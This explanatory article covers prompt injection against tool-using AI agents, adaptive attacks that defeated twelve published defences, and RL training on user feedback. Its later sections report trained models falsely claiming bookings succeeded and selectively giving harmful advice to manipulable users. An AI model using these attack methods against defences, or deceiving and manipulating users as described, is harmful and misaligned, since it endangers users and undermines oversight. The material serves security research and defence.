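# How language models adapt to feedback against their safeguards, and how tool-using agents are defended

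## How language models use tools, and what their safeguards are

A large language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers, and produces its answer one token at a time. Since about 2023, companies have connected these models to other software, so that a model's output can search an inbox, run a program or move money. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. A safeguard is anything that developers train into the model or place around it to stop harmful behaviour, such as a learned habit of refusing dangerous requests or a rule that blocks payments above a certain sum.

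A safeguard that works at first may fail after repeated attempts. Attackers can reword an input until it works, training can reward the behaviour that a safeguard is meant to prevent, and an agent can look for a way round an obstacle. Such a failure produces bad text in a chatbot, but can lead an agent to make an unwanted payment or delete a file.

### How training produces a safeguard

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, which teaches it to continue text fluently but little else. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well or declines a dangerous request. This adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the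 weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores are based on people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) write in *Not what you've signed up for* that one motive for RLHF is to prevent unwanted output, such as hate speech and invented facts. A model trained this way only tends to refuse such requests, and rewording a request can make a refusal less likely. The scores also only approximate what the developers want, so a model can learn to score well in ways they did not intend, which is called reward hacking.

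### One turn of an agent

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the electricity bill in their inbox and pay it. The assistant has tools for searching emails, opening them and making bank payments. The inbox also holds an email from a stranger that contains a planted request to pay a different account.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, break the agent's loop into six steps. The agent first receives the user's request and a system prompt, in which the developer describes the assistant's job and the available tools. It may then fetch background material from a database, and it may write out some reasoning. Next, the model generates a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here, the call might search the inbox for the word "electricity". Ordinary software carries out the call, then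 adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model has as input, and the loop starts again. On later passes, the model generates calls to open an email and then to make a payment. The turn ends when it writes an answer to the user instead of another call.

The model writes a request, and a conventional program that holds the user's credentials acts on it, so the model never accesses the bank account directly. Developers can install a reference monitor between the model and the program, which is fixed code that checks every request against a policy.

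OpenAI's guide to the message format of gpt-oss, its family of openly downloadable models, gives every message one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. What most people call the system prompt goes into the developer message. Reserved tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and another marks a tool call, at which point the software should stop generating text and run the call. In the guide's example, a user asks about the weather. The software appends the tool's result as a new message, then runs the model again on the whole sequence, including the system message, the user's question, the model's earlier reasoning and the new result. For cases where instructions conflict, the guide ranks the roles, with system messages at the top and tool results at the bottom. The format does not enforce this ranking, so it holds to the extent that the model learned it.

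### Why instructions and data share one stream

By the time the assistant is ready to pay, its context is a single sequence of tokens containing the developer's instructions, the user's request, the real bill and the stranger's email. The role markers are also tokens in that sequence.

Software engineers have met this kind of problem before in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If a website builds its queries by pasting in whatever a visitor types, the visitor can type something that the database runs as a command. This is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries prevent it. The program first fixes the structure of the query, leaving blanks, and then fills them with the visitor's text, which the database can only treat as a value.

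The fix for SQL injection does not carry over to language models. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attribute the difference to grammar. SQL's grammar lets a parser tell code from data, but English has no grammar that separates commands from information in this way, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C gave much the same explanation in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, writing that inside a model there is only ever the "next token".

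Role markers label text as coming from a user or a tool, but in tests on four open models, how the text sounded had far more influence on which role the model assigned it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to detect the assigned role. They then relabelled the users' words in 200 real conversations as tool output. The classifiers still put the probability that this text came from a user at 76 to 88%, and the probability that it came from a tool at no more than 20%. The four models were of moderate size, so the largest commercial systems may separate roles better. Outsiders cannot run this check without access to a model's activations.

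David C concludes that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using privileges they lack on their behalf. An assistant with access to a bank account fits this description well. He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the weakness and advises designers to limit the damage. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the same premise but are more hopeful. They argue that a system can be secure even if its model is vulnerable, provided its designers give up on building an agent that can do anything. Both positions rely on the software around the model for security.

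In the bill example, separation would be awkward even with a perfect parser. The assistant cannot simply ignore the content of emails, because the amount and the account number are in the electricity company's email. Neither the user nor the developer wrote either email, so both are untrusted, but the assistant has to act on the one from the electricity company.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the safeguards against them

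A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer forbids. A prompt injection is a set of instructions, planted in content that a model reads, that turns the model against the intent of its user or developer. People often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, as Willison (2024), the programmer who popularised the term, complains in a post. The practical difference is who gets hurt, since the user is the adversary in a jailbreak but the victim in the bill example.

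Most researchers divide prompt injections by how they arrive. In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the model's prompt, for instance to override what the developer told it. In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves the instructions in an email, a web page or a file, and the agent reads them while working. Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect injection in 2023 and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on their own test applications. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues choose not to make this distinction. Research has moved towards indirect injection, which is the subject of 20 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025. The other 17 concern direct injection.

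Beurer-Kellner and colleagues sort the safeguards against injection by where they act:

- At the level of the model, developers train or prompt it to resist planted instructions. This helps and guarantees nothing.
- At the level of the user, the software asks for confirmation before a sensitive action, say a payment to a new account. A tired person who has already approved forty such requests may approve the forty-first without reading it.
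- At the level of the system, a detector can scan incoming emails for suspicious text, or the software can restrict what the agent is able to do once it has read them. Detectors are usually models themselves, so an attacker has a second model to fool and may well manage it.

### Where feedback acts

Feedback can work against these safeguards in the attacker's input, in the model's weights, and in the agent's context and memory.

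An attacker whose first email fails can send another with different wording, and can automate the search for wording that works. The attacker needs some feedback, but it can be very limited. By Wang and colleagues' count, the attacker cannot see the model's internals in 28 of the 37 attack papers, and some of these attacks require feedback only on whether an attempt succeeded.

Feedback changes a model's weights during training. If developers reward an assistant for every bill it pays, whether or not it asked permission first, training can teach it to stop asking.

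The context changes within a single task. When the bank rejects a payment, the error message is added to the context, and the model's next call depends on it. Many agents also keep a memory, which is a set of notes that the software stores and puts back into the context in later sessions. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a planted instruction copied into this memory can persist across sessions, even after the user has deleted the email it came from.

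### How to score an attack and a defence

The attack success rate is either the share of single attempts that achieve the attacker's goal or the share of test cases in which at least one of several attempts does. The second measure matters when an attacker can retry, for example by sending a user many emails. For Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model from the AI company Anthropic, Narisetty and colleagues cite the developer's figures for indirect injection in coding tasks, which are 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). The measured figure is well below that, presumably because the attack failed on nearly every attempt in some test cases and succeeded early in others.

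Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that an agent still completes with a defence in place. Utility and attack success rate should be reported together, because an agent that refuses to open any email has an attack success rate of zero but also fails at legitimate tasks, such as paying a bill that arrives by email.

Test results also depend on which attacks the testers used. A static attack set is a fixed list written before the defence existed, while an adaptive attack is designed or optimised against that particular defence. A defence can do very well against static attacks and badly against adaptive ones, since it is easy to build a defence that blocks known attacks.

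### AgentDojo

Much of the evidence on defences for agents comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated environments (an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank), each with tools that read and change its data. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill saved in a file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Each security test pairs one user task with one injection task from the same environment, and the benchmark includes every such pair.

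The injected text goes into places where a stranger could plausibly write, such as the body of an email or a file. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adds that AgentDojo runs the injection tasks on their own, as if the user had asked for them, which shows whether the agent can do them.

The benchmark had 629 pairs at launch. *SecOPD* (2026), which tests a training-based defence, counts 949 in version 1.2.1. All of the growth is in the workspace suite, which now has 560 pairs. That total implies 14 injection tasks, up from 6. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified copy of the benchmark in the US government's data catalogue, contributed at least some of the new injection tasks, including ones about stealing data in bulk.

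| Suite | Tools (2024) | User tasks (2024) | Injection tasks (2024) | Pairs (2024) | Pairs (v1.2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

After each run, a fixed function scores the result by inspecting the state of the environment. It checks, for example, whether money has moved and to whom. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge too. They report benign utility (the share of user tasks solved with no attack present), utility under attack, and the targeted attack success rate (the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal).

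An agent can have a low attack success rate without resisting the attack, partly because an attack counts only if the attacker's whole goal is completed. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes the check as requiring the specified goal with the required arguments. In the 2024 tests, one travel injection demanded both a hotel booking and an email with personal data, and it scored 0% against OpenAI's GPT-4o even though the model often did one of the two. A low rate can also come from an agent that does nothing. *Render Before Reading* found an attack success rate of zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt, but the transcripts showed that the model often put off financial actions whose details were incomplete. The experimenters changed the prompt to tell the agent that it had enough information to act.

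Papers define utility under attack differently. Debenedetti and colleagues define it as solving the user's task without adversarial side effects, whereas *SecOPD* treats it as separate from attack success, so an agent that pays the electricity company and then the attacker would count as both useful and successfully attacked. The measure also has a problem in the bill-paying task, where *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the injected text replaced the contents of the bill, so no agent could have known what to pay.

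Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo as a benchmark to which others could add adaptive attacks. Their own adaptive attack only picked the best of four ready-made wordings for each pair of user task and injection task. Narisetty and colleagues complain that most of the headline results for defences that enforce security outside the model still come from fixed attack sets such as AgentDojo's.

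The choice of tasks also favours some defences over others. In 17% of the original pairs, the tools needed for the user's task are enough to carry out the attack as well. The electricity bill is one example, because the honest and fraudulent payments use the same tool with different account numbers. In the remaining pairs, a defence can prevent many of the attacks by removing the tools that the task does not need. Wang and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks concentrate on tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full, and that this makes defences that isolate the agent from what it reads look better than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026), a successor with a similar structure, therefore uses tasks, including shopping, email and paying bills, in which the agent must revise its plan in response to what it finds.

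## How attackers refine inputs from a model's responses

AgentDojo's standard attack uses a fixed template. An adaptive attacker can revise the text after each failure, and a program can repeat this hundreds of times.

### The loop behind adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most adaptive attacks as the same four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each one by how close it came to the goal, selects the most promising, and updates the method that produces the next batch. In the bill-paying example, one planted email might have no effect, while another gets the assistant to look up the attacker's account. Both emails failed, but the attacker now knows to build on the second.

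The main difficulty is scoring partial progress. If the attacker learns only whether an attempt succeeded, almost every early candidate scores zero and the search is close to random guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model read the target model's output and score each attempt from 1 to 10.

The available scores depend on the attacker's access. With full access, often called white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how a small change to the input would change the output. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access. More limited access reveals only output scores, such as the probability of each possible next token or a detector's confidence that a text is malicious. Many attackers see only the finished text, as an ordinary customer does.

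Nasr and colleagues used attacks from four families:

- Gradient attacks need white-box access. They calculate which changes of token would make the unwanted answer more likely, and make those changes. The idea comes from attacks on image classifiers, where it works extremely well because pixels can change by tiny amounts. Words cannot, and the results on language models are unreliable. The best-known method, GCG, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce about 20 tokens.
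- Reinforcement learning trains the attacker's own model. That model gets five tries per session, seeing the target's response and a score after each, and runs 32 sessions on every test case. Training then makes the kinds of text that scored well more likely.
- Search keeps a pool of candidates and asks a language model to write variations on the better ones. Nobody's weights change. The budget was 800 queries per test case.
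- Human testers do all of this by hand, and often do it better.

The automated attackers were prone to reward hacking. Against one defence, the reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score by exploiting a general quirk of language models, which revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their reported successes by hand.

### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

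The 14 researchers, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each of 12 defences. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an instruction optimised to resist jailbreaks. Another three (StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers) fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are detectors that screen text entering or leaving the model.

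The remaining two defenses depend on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text, and treats a failure as a sign that the model followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, they probably came from the untrusted text.

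The attacks defeated all 12 defenses. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%. Against Spotlighting and sandwiching, the success rate rose from as low as 1% under the benchmark's fixed attack to above 95%. Reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers and every case tried against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it diverted the model to a different task, which the model performed with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model. PIGuard did best of the detectors, with an attack success rate of 71%.

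The search attack counts as successful on a test case if at least one of up to 800 attempts works, whereas the fixed attack uses a single template. The jump from 1% to above 95% therefore reflects both the attacker's adaptation and the extra tries. The 1% also makes spotlighting look more effective than it is alone, because it was tested on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting let through 28% of the fixed attacks.

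Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack on four models, using 80 AgentDojo cases from the Slack, travel and workspace suites. Results for two of the models look quite different:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, utility | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
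| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence at all, so it cannot tell a good defence from a useless one on that model. The search attack can. It succeeded in 75% of cases against the undefended model and in about half with spotlighting or PIGuard, which is a real reduction. The paper's headline, success rates above 90% for most defences, is therefore too harsh for this model at this budget. Nasr and colleagues believe that more attempts would close the gap, but they did not run them. (The Protect AI figures leave out goals that the detector's redactions made impossible, so they cover slightly different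 cases.)

PIGuard was relatively successful, but with it in place Gemini completed only 39% of legitimate tasks, down from 74%. Many of the successful injections did not look harmful out of context, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary text.

All 12 defences leave the final decision to a model. Nasr and colleagues did not test systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted, because the design of those systems would block their attack in most of the chosen cases. There is much less evidence on defences outside the model, though in one small test by Narisetty and colleagues, a hand-written adaptive attack did no better than fixed attacks against a permission system.

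### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges paired an AgentDojo user task with an attacker's goal. Participants entered a text, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and learned at the end whether they had succeeded. They did not know which defences, if any, they faced, but they beat every challenge.

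But most of their individual attempts failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with one of the two prompting defences, between 0.2 and 0.9% of submissions succeeded. A defence can stop more than 99% of attempts and still fail in every case where enough people try. The success rate per submission is also a poor measure of a defence, because the contest rewarded shorter texts and people kept resubmitting trimmed versions of what had already worked. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was higher with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), but the detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

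The contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries, and people together succeeded in all of them. However, the search was run only once, while up to several hundred people attempted each scenario and a single success counted. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. So the search was roughly as good as one persistent human, and several independent runs would probably have done better.

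### What repeated attempts add up to

If each of k independent attempts has the same chance p of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The reported success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 are 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. The rates for ten and a hundred attempts are lower than the formula gives with p = 4.7%, as they would be for any mixture of easy and hard test cases.

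A crude model of such a mixture reproduces the reported rates almost exactly. If attacks never succeed in 37% of cases, and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding in the other 63%, the predicted success rates are 4.7% after one attempt, about 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred.

Three data points are too few to establish this model. For example, a case where attacks succeed once in 10,000 attempts would look immune after a hundred. But if the model is roughly right, an attacker who has failed a hundred times would do better to change the goal or the setting than to keep trying.

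The Opus 4.5 figures almost certainly describe tool use in general, although Narisetty and colleagues attribute them to adaptive attacks on coding agents. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the same three numbers but attributes them to a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic's system card, which reports tests of a new model, lists Gray Swan's benchmark for tool use separately from the tests with adaptive attackers in coding.

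Later models have comparable figures on other tests. VentureBeat reports rates for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, where the agent clicks and types on a screen. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark for indirect injection.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
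|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 33.6% (10), 63.0% (100) | 38%, 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% (200) | practically 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% (15) | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% (15) | 3% |

The measured rate is below the prediction in every row. The fall from 63.0% to 2.0% does not measure progress, because the rows do not all come from the same test. The last two rows do, and Opus 5 did clearly better on that test than Opus 4.8. Rival models did worse, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts in 16.5% of cases against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 variant. These results date from July 2026, before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

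The success rate of attacks on a single model can vary widely between tests. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 78.6% of the graphical-interface cases, or 57.1% with added safeguards, but VentureBeat reports a rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a rate of 63.0% on tool use, but another VentureBeat article reports 0% over 200 attempts in a computer-use test. These zeros don't show that the models are immune, and neither does the result for Opus 5 as a browser agent, for which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios.

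Most developers publish less than this. VentureBeat compared developers' documents from the first half of 2026 and found that only Anthropic reported how attackers' success rate rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 had one score, for known attacks on one type of connection to outside services. A single-attempt score against known attacks is among the least informative results a developer could publish. Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

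### Learning from failure, as opposed to trying again

Repeated attempts can succeed through luck or because the attacker learns from each failure. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark that can separate the two. In each of its 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another that is doing a task such as reviewing code or assessing suppliers. The attacker controls one piece of the text that the defender reads, such as a supplier's answer to a questionnaire. After a failure, the attacker sees the defender's reply and feedback from the scoring code, then tries again, for up to 15 rounds. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds.

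Jain and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders, in 945 contests. If only the first round counts, the attackers succeeded in none of the contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and in 1.0% of those against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and the rates were still rising when the contests ended. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML gives slightly higher rates, 8.3 to 19.0%.)

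The most informative experiment is small and covers three scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers with the same 15 attempts but no record of them won none of 36. With so few contests, the true success rate without a record could be as high as about 10%, but the difference is too large to be chance. In these scenarios, learning accounted for nearly all of the success. The formula for independent attempts can therefore underestimate an attacker's success as well as overestimate it, because an attacker who learns has a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first.

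Some of the difference between the first round and the fifteenth comes from the benchmark's design, because Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios to favour ones in which attacks could succeed over several rounds. The benchmark also defines success loosely in places. Of the 108 successful attacks, 30 come from one scenario that counts an attack as successful if a forbidden referral code appears in any draft reply, even a reply to the attacker's own message. The defending models had no working tools, so success meant that a model wrote something forbidden, not that any money or data moved.

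The attackers often learned tactics that were specific to one model. In a follow-up with 60 contests for each defender in each scenario, Opus revealed a previous user's password in 30, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. When attackers used a forged claim of authority to get a research paper accepted, Gemini complied 26 times, GPT-5.4 once and Opus never. Averaging each model's results across scenarios would hide both weaknesses.

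Adding a paragraph that told the defender to distrust later additions contradicting the main text reduced successful attacks across six scenarios from 110 to 70 out of 270. The instruction eliminated them in the two scenarios about false authority, including the one with the research paper, but made no difference in the password scenario, as one would expect of a defense written for a known trick.

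Memory also helped defenders. Attacks succeeded in 57.4% of contests when the defender started afresh and in 31.5% when it kept the earlier conversation in its context. This may help less in practice, because some attackers can avoid the defender's memory by opening a new session or by sending a new email to an assistant that handles each one separately.

### Attackers with little feedback

Most of these experiments give attackers more feedback than they would usually get in practice. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant does not see its reasoning or tool calls, and may never get a reply. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, contestants watched the agent live, and the search attack received the detectors' confidence scores. The researchers justify this by the old security convention of assuming that the attacker knows the system and has ample computing power. They wanted to know whether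 a defence could be broken at all, and did not try to measure how hard it was to break.

Some evidence suggests that these attacks are hard to carry out, which matters to anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers without a record of their attempts made no progress. Limiting how often a customer can query a service would also make a method like GCG, which uses 256,000 queries, impractical.

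Rate limits are a weaker protection against the other methods. Where the search attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 with no defence and 46 with PIGuard, the highest for any defence on that model. Few services could impose a limit that low on ordinary customers. Knowing how the defence worked helped the search less than one might expect. Against MELON on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without that knowledge and in 95% with full knowledge.

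An attacker can also spread attempts over many victims without feedback from any of them. In the reported benchmark, single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If that rate held in real inboxes, a planted email that reached 10,000 assistants would succeed about 20 times on average.

An attacker who gets no feedback from the victim's system can also rehearse on a different copy. The attacker opens an account with the same product, or downloads a similar model, refines the attack there and sends the victim only the finished version. Whether this works depends on how well attacks transfer. Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of inputs from 62 contests, three times against each of the three models. The sequences worked in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten and in 11.8% against the other two. Transfer between different models was very uneven.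 Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. An attacker can therefore rehearse fairly reliably on the same model, but not on a weaker one.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, found that attacks transferred much better between agents that browse the web. They built 360 mock web pages, each with an ordinary-looking pop-up whose button led to a harmful download, a fake sign-in page or a request for permissions. The agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that can read screenshots. One type of agent saw only the screen, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. An attack succeeded if the agent requested the file, typed something into the sign-in page or granted the permission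 before a defence intervened.

The fixed version of each page used standard wording. For the adaptive version, a language model that knew how the defence worked rewrote the pop-up for up to ten rounds, using the defence's own explanations as feedback. Zhang and colleagues report that adaptive attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs for both types of agent, averaged over 10 or 11 defences. Adaptation added only about 11 and 14 percentage points, since the fixed pages already succeeded in 81% and 78% of runs by the same averages. Most of the defences had hardly any effect even against the fixed pages.

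Adapting the attacks made a large difference where a defence had been working. SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots, limited the success rate of fixed attacks to 15.9% against agents given the list of page elements and 24.3% against agents given only the screen. Adaptation raised these rates to 80.6% and 78.3%. It made less difference against DeAction, which checks each proposed action against the user's task. For agents given the list, attack success rose from 70.4% to 74.1%. DeAction also raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

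Zhang and colleagues tested transfer by taking pages that had worked against Qwen and showing them, unchanged, to agents running on two other models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, behind the same defences. The pages succeeded in 84 to 95% of runs on average. These rates overstate how well a random attack would transfer, because the test included only pages that had already succeeded. Even so, pages refined to get past SnapGuard with Qwen running the agent succeeded in 82 to 97% of runs with the other two models, so for this attack an attacker needs a copy of the defence but not of the victim's model.

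These rates are far above the 11.8% that Jain and colleagues found, probably because the attacks work differently. All three browsing models click through interruptions to get on with the task, and a pop-up that resembles a normal part of a website exploits this. The attacks in *Adaptive Adversaries* often relied on the peculiarities of one model. The browsing agents also ran on fairly small models, so the largest commercial ones may not be as easy to fool.

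Zhang and colleagues also let the defender adapt by retraining a detector called WARD on their own attack pages. The attack's success rate against it fell from around 90% to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% for both kinds of agent to 38.9% for agents given only the screen and 76.7% for agents given the list. The comparison used the fixed pages, so it doesn't show how the retrained detector would perform if the attacker adapted again.

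## How training on feedback can weaken a model's safeguards

Training on feedback changes the model itself, whereas an attacker who refines a planted email leaves the model unchanged. A safeguard lost through training is therefore lost for every later user, and this can happen without any attacker.

### What the training objective favours

A model trained only to score well could drift a long way from ordinary language, towards odd text that happens to fool the scorer. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The standard objective is to maximise

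E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y is a reply, r is the reward, π₀ is the starting model and π is the model in training. The first term is the average reward of replies drawn from π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities for different replies have moved from those of π₀, and β sets the price of moving.

The reward can come from people's ratings, another model's ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats all three as versions of one method, with reward hacking as their shared weakness.

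For any given prompt, the best possible π has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

π* multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(reward/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is the optimum because the objective can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't affect the first term, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

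In an invented example, a payment fails, and in 0.1% of its replies the assistant tells the user that it went through. Users like good news, so this reply earns a reward 1 point higher than any honest one. If β is 0.1, its probability rises by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, relative to the others. The false reply then has a weight of about 22.0, against 0.999 for all the honest replies together, so its share after rescaling is 22.0/23.0, or about 96%.

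The result depends heavily on β. When β is 0.2, the probability of the lie rises to 13%, but when β is 1, it barely moves, reaching 0.3%. Earlier safety training also helps by making the lie less likely to begin with. If its probability started at one in a million, training with a β of 0.1 would raise it to only about 2%. But if a developer then trained again using the new model as the starting point, the probability would rise above 99%.

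A real training run can fall well short of these figures. The formula describes perfect training, but in practice a model learns only from the replies it produces, and it may never produce a reply that has a probability of one in a million.

### Feedback gaming with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on user feedback finds and amplifies such rare behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their scenarios. They then trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. Companies have good reason to train this way, since users' ratings are free and reflect what customers like.

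In each round, the simulated users scored a new batch of conversations, and the best and worst sixteenths became the positive and negative examples. The researchers then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which can learn from separate good and bad examples without needing two replies to the same prompt. They repeated this until the scores stopped rising. KTO's objective differs from the standard one but has a β with a similar role, which they set to 0.1.

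There were four environments, with about 128,000 different opening situations between them:

| Environment | Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user is tempted by drink, drugs, theft or violence | Support for giving in | To encourage it |
| Booking-assistance | The booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
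| Action-advice | A user is unsure about a harmful step, such as skipping medication | A pleasant experience after taking the step | To leave out the risks |
| Political-questions | A user's question reveals their politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one example from the booking environment, the error message included an instruction not to give false information, but the trained model still made the kind of false claim that training had rewarded, saying it had reserved a table.

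Realistically, not every user would reward bad advice, especially in conversations that resemble therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that they gave good ratings to harmful replies. The model could also read notes about each user, of the kind that a chatbot's memory feature might store. With just 2% of users gameable, the model learned to give harmful replies to those users and behaved normally with the rest. In one example, it received almost identical messages from two chefs who had each shouted at his staff and his wife. It praised the chef whose notes described him as independent for facing his anger, but told the one whose notes described him as gullible that his wife should be more submissive.

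That cue is very obvious. In follow-up experiments, the model also learned to target users by arbitrary traits, by subtle differences in their first message, or by what they wrote later, although it sometimes had slightly more trouble telling users apart. Half of the users in those experiments were gameable, so the paper shows targeting of a tiny minority and targeting by subtle cues, but only separately.

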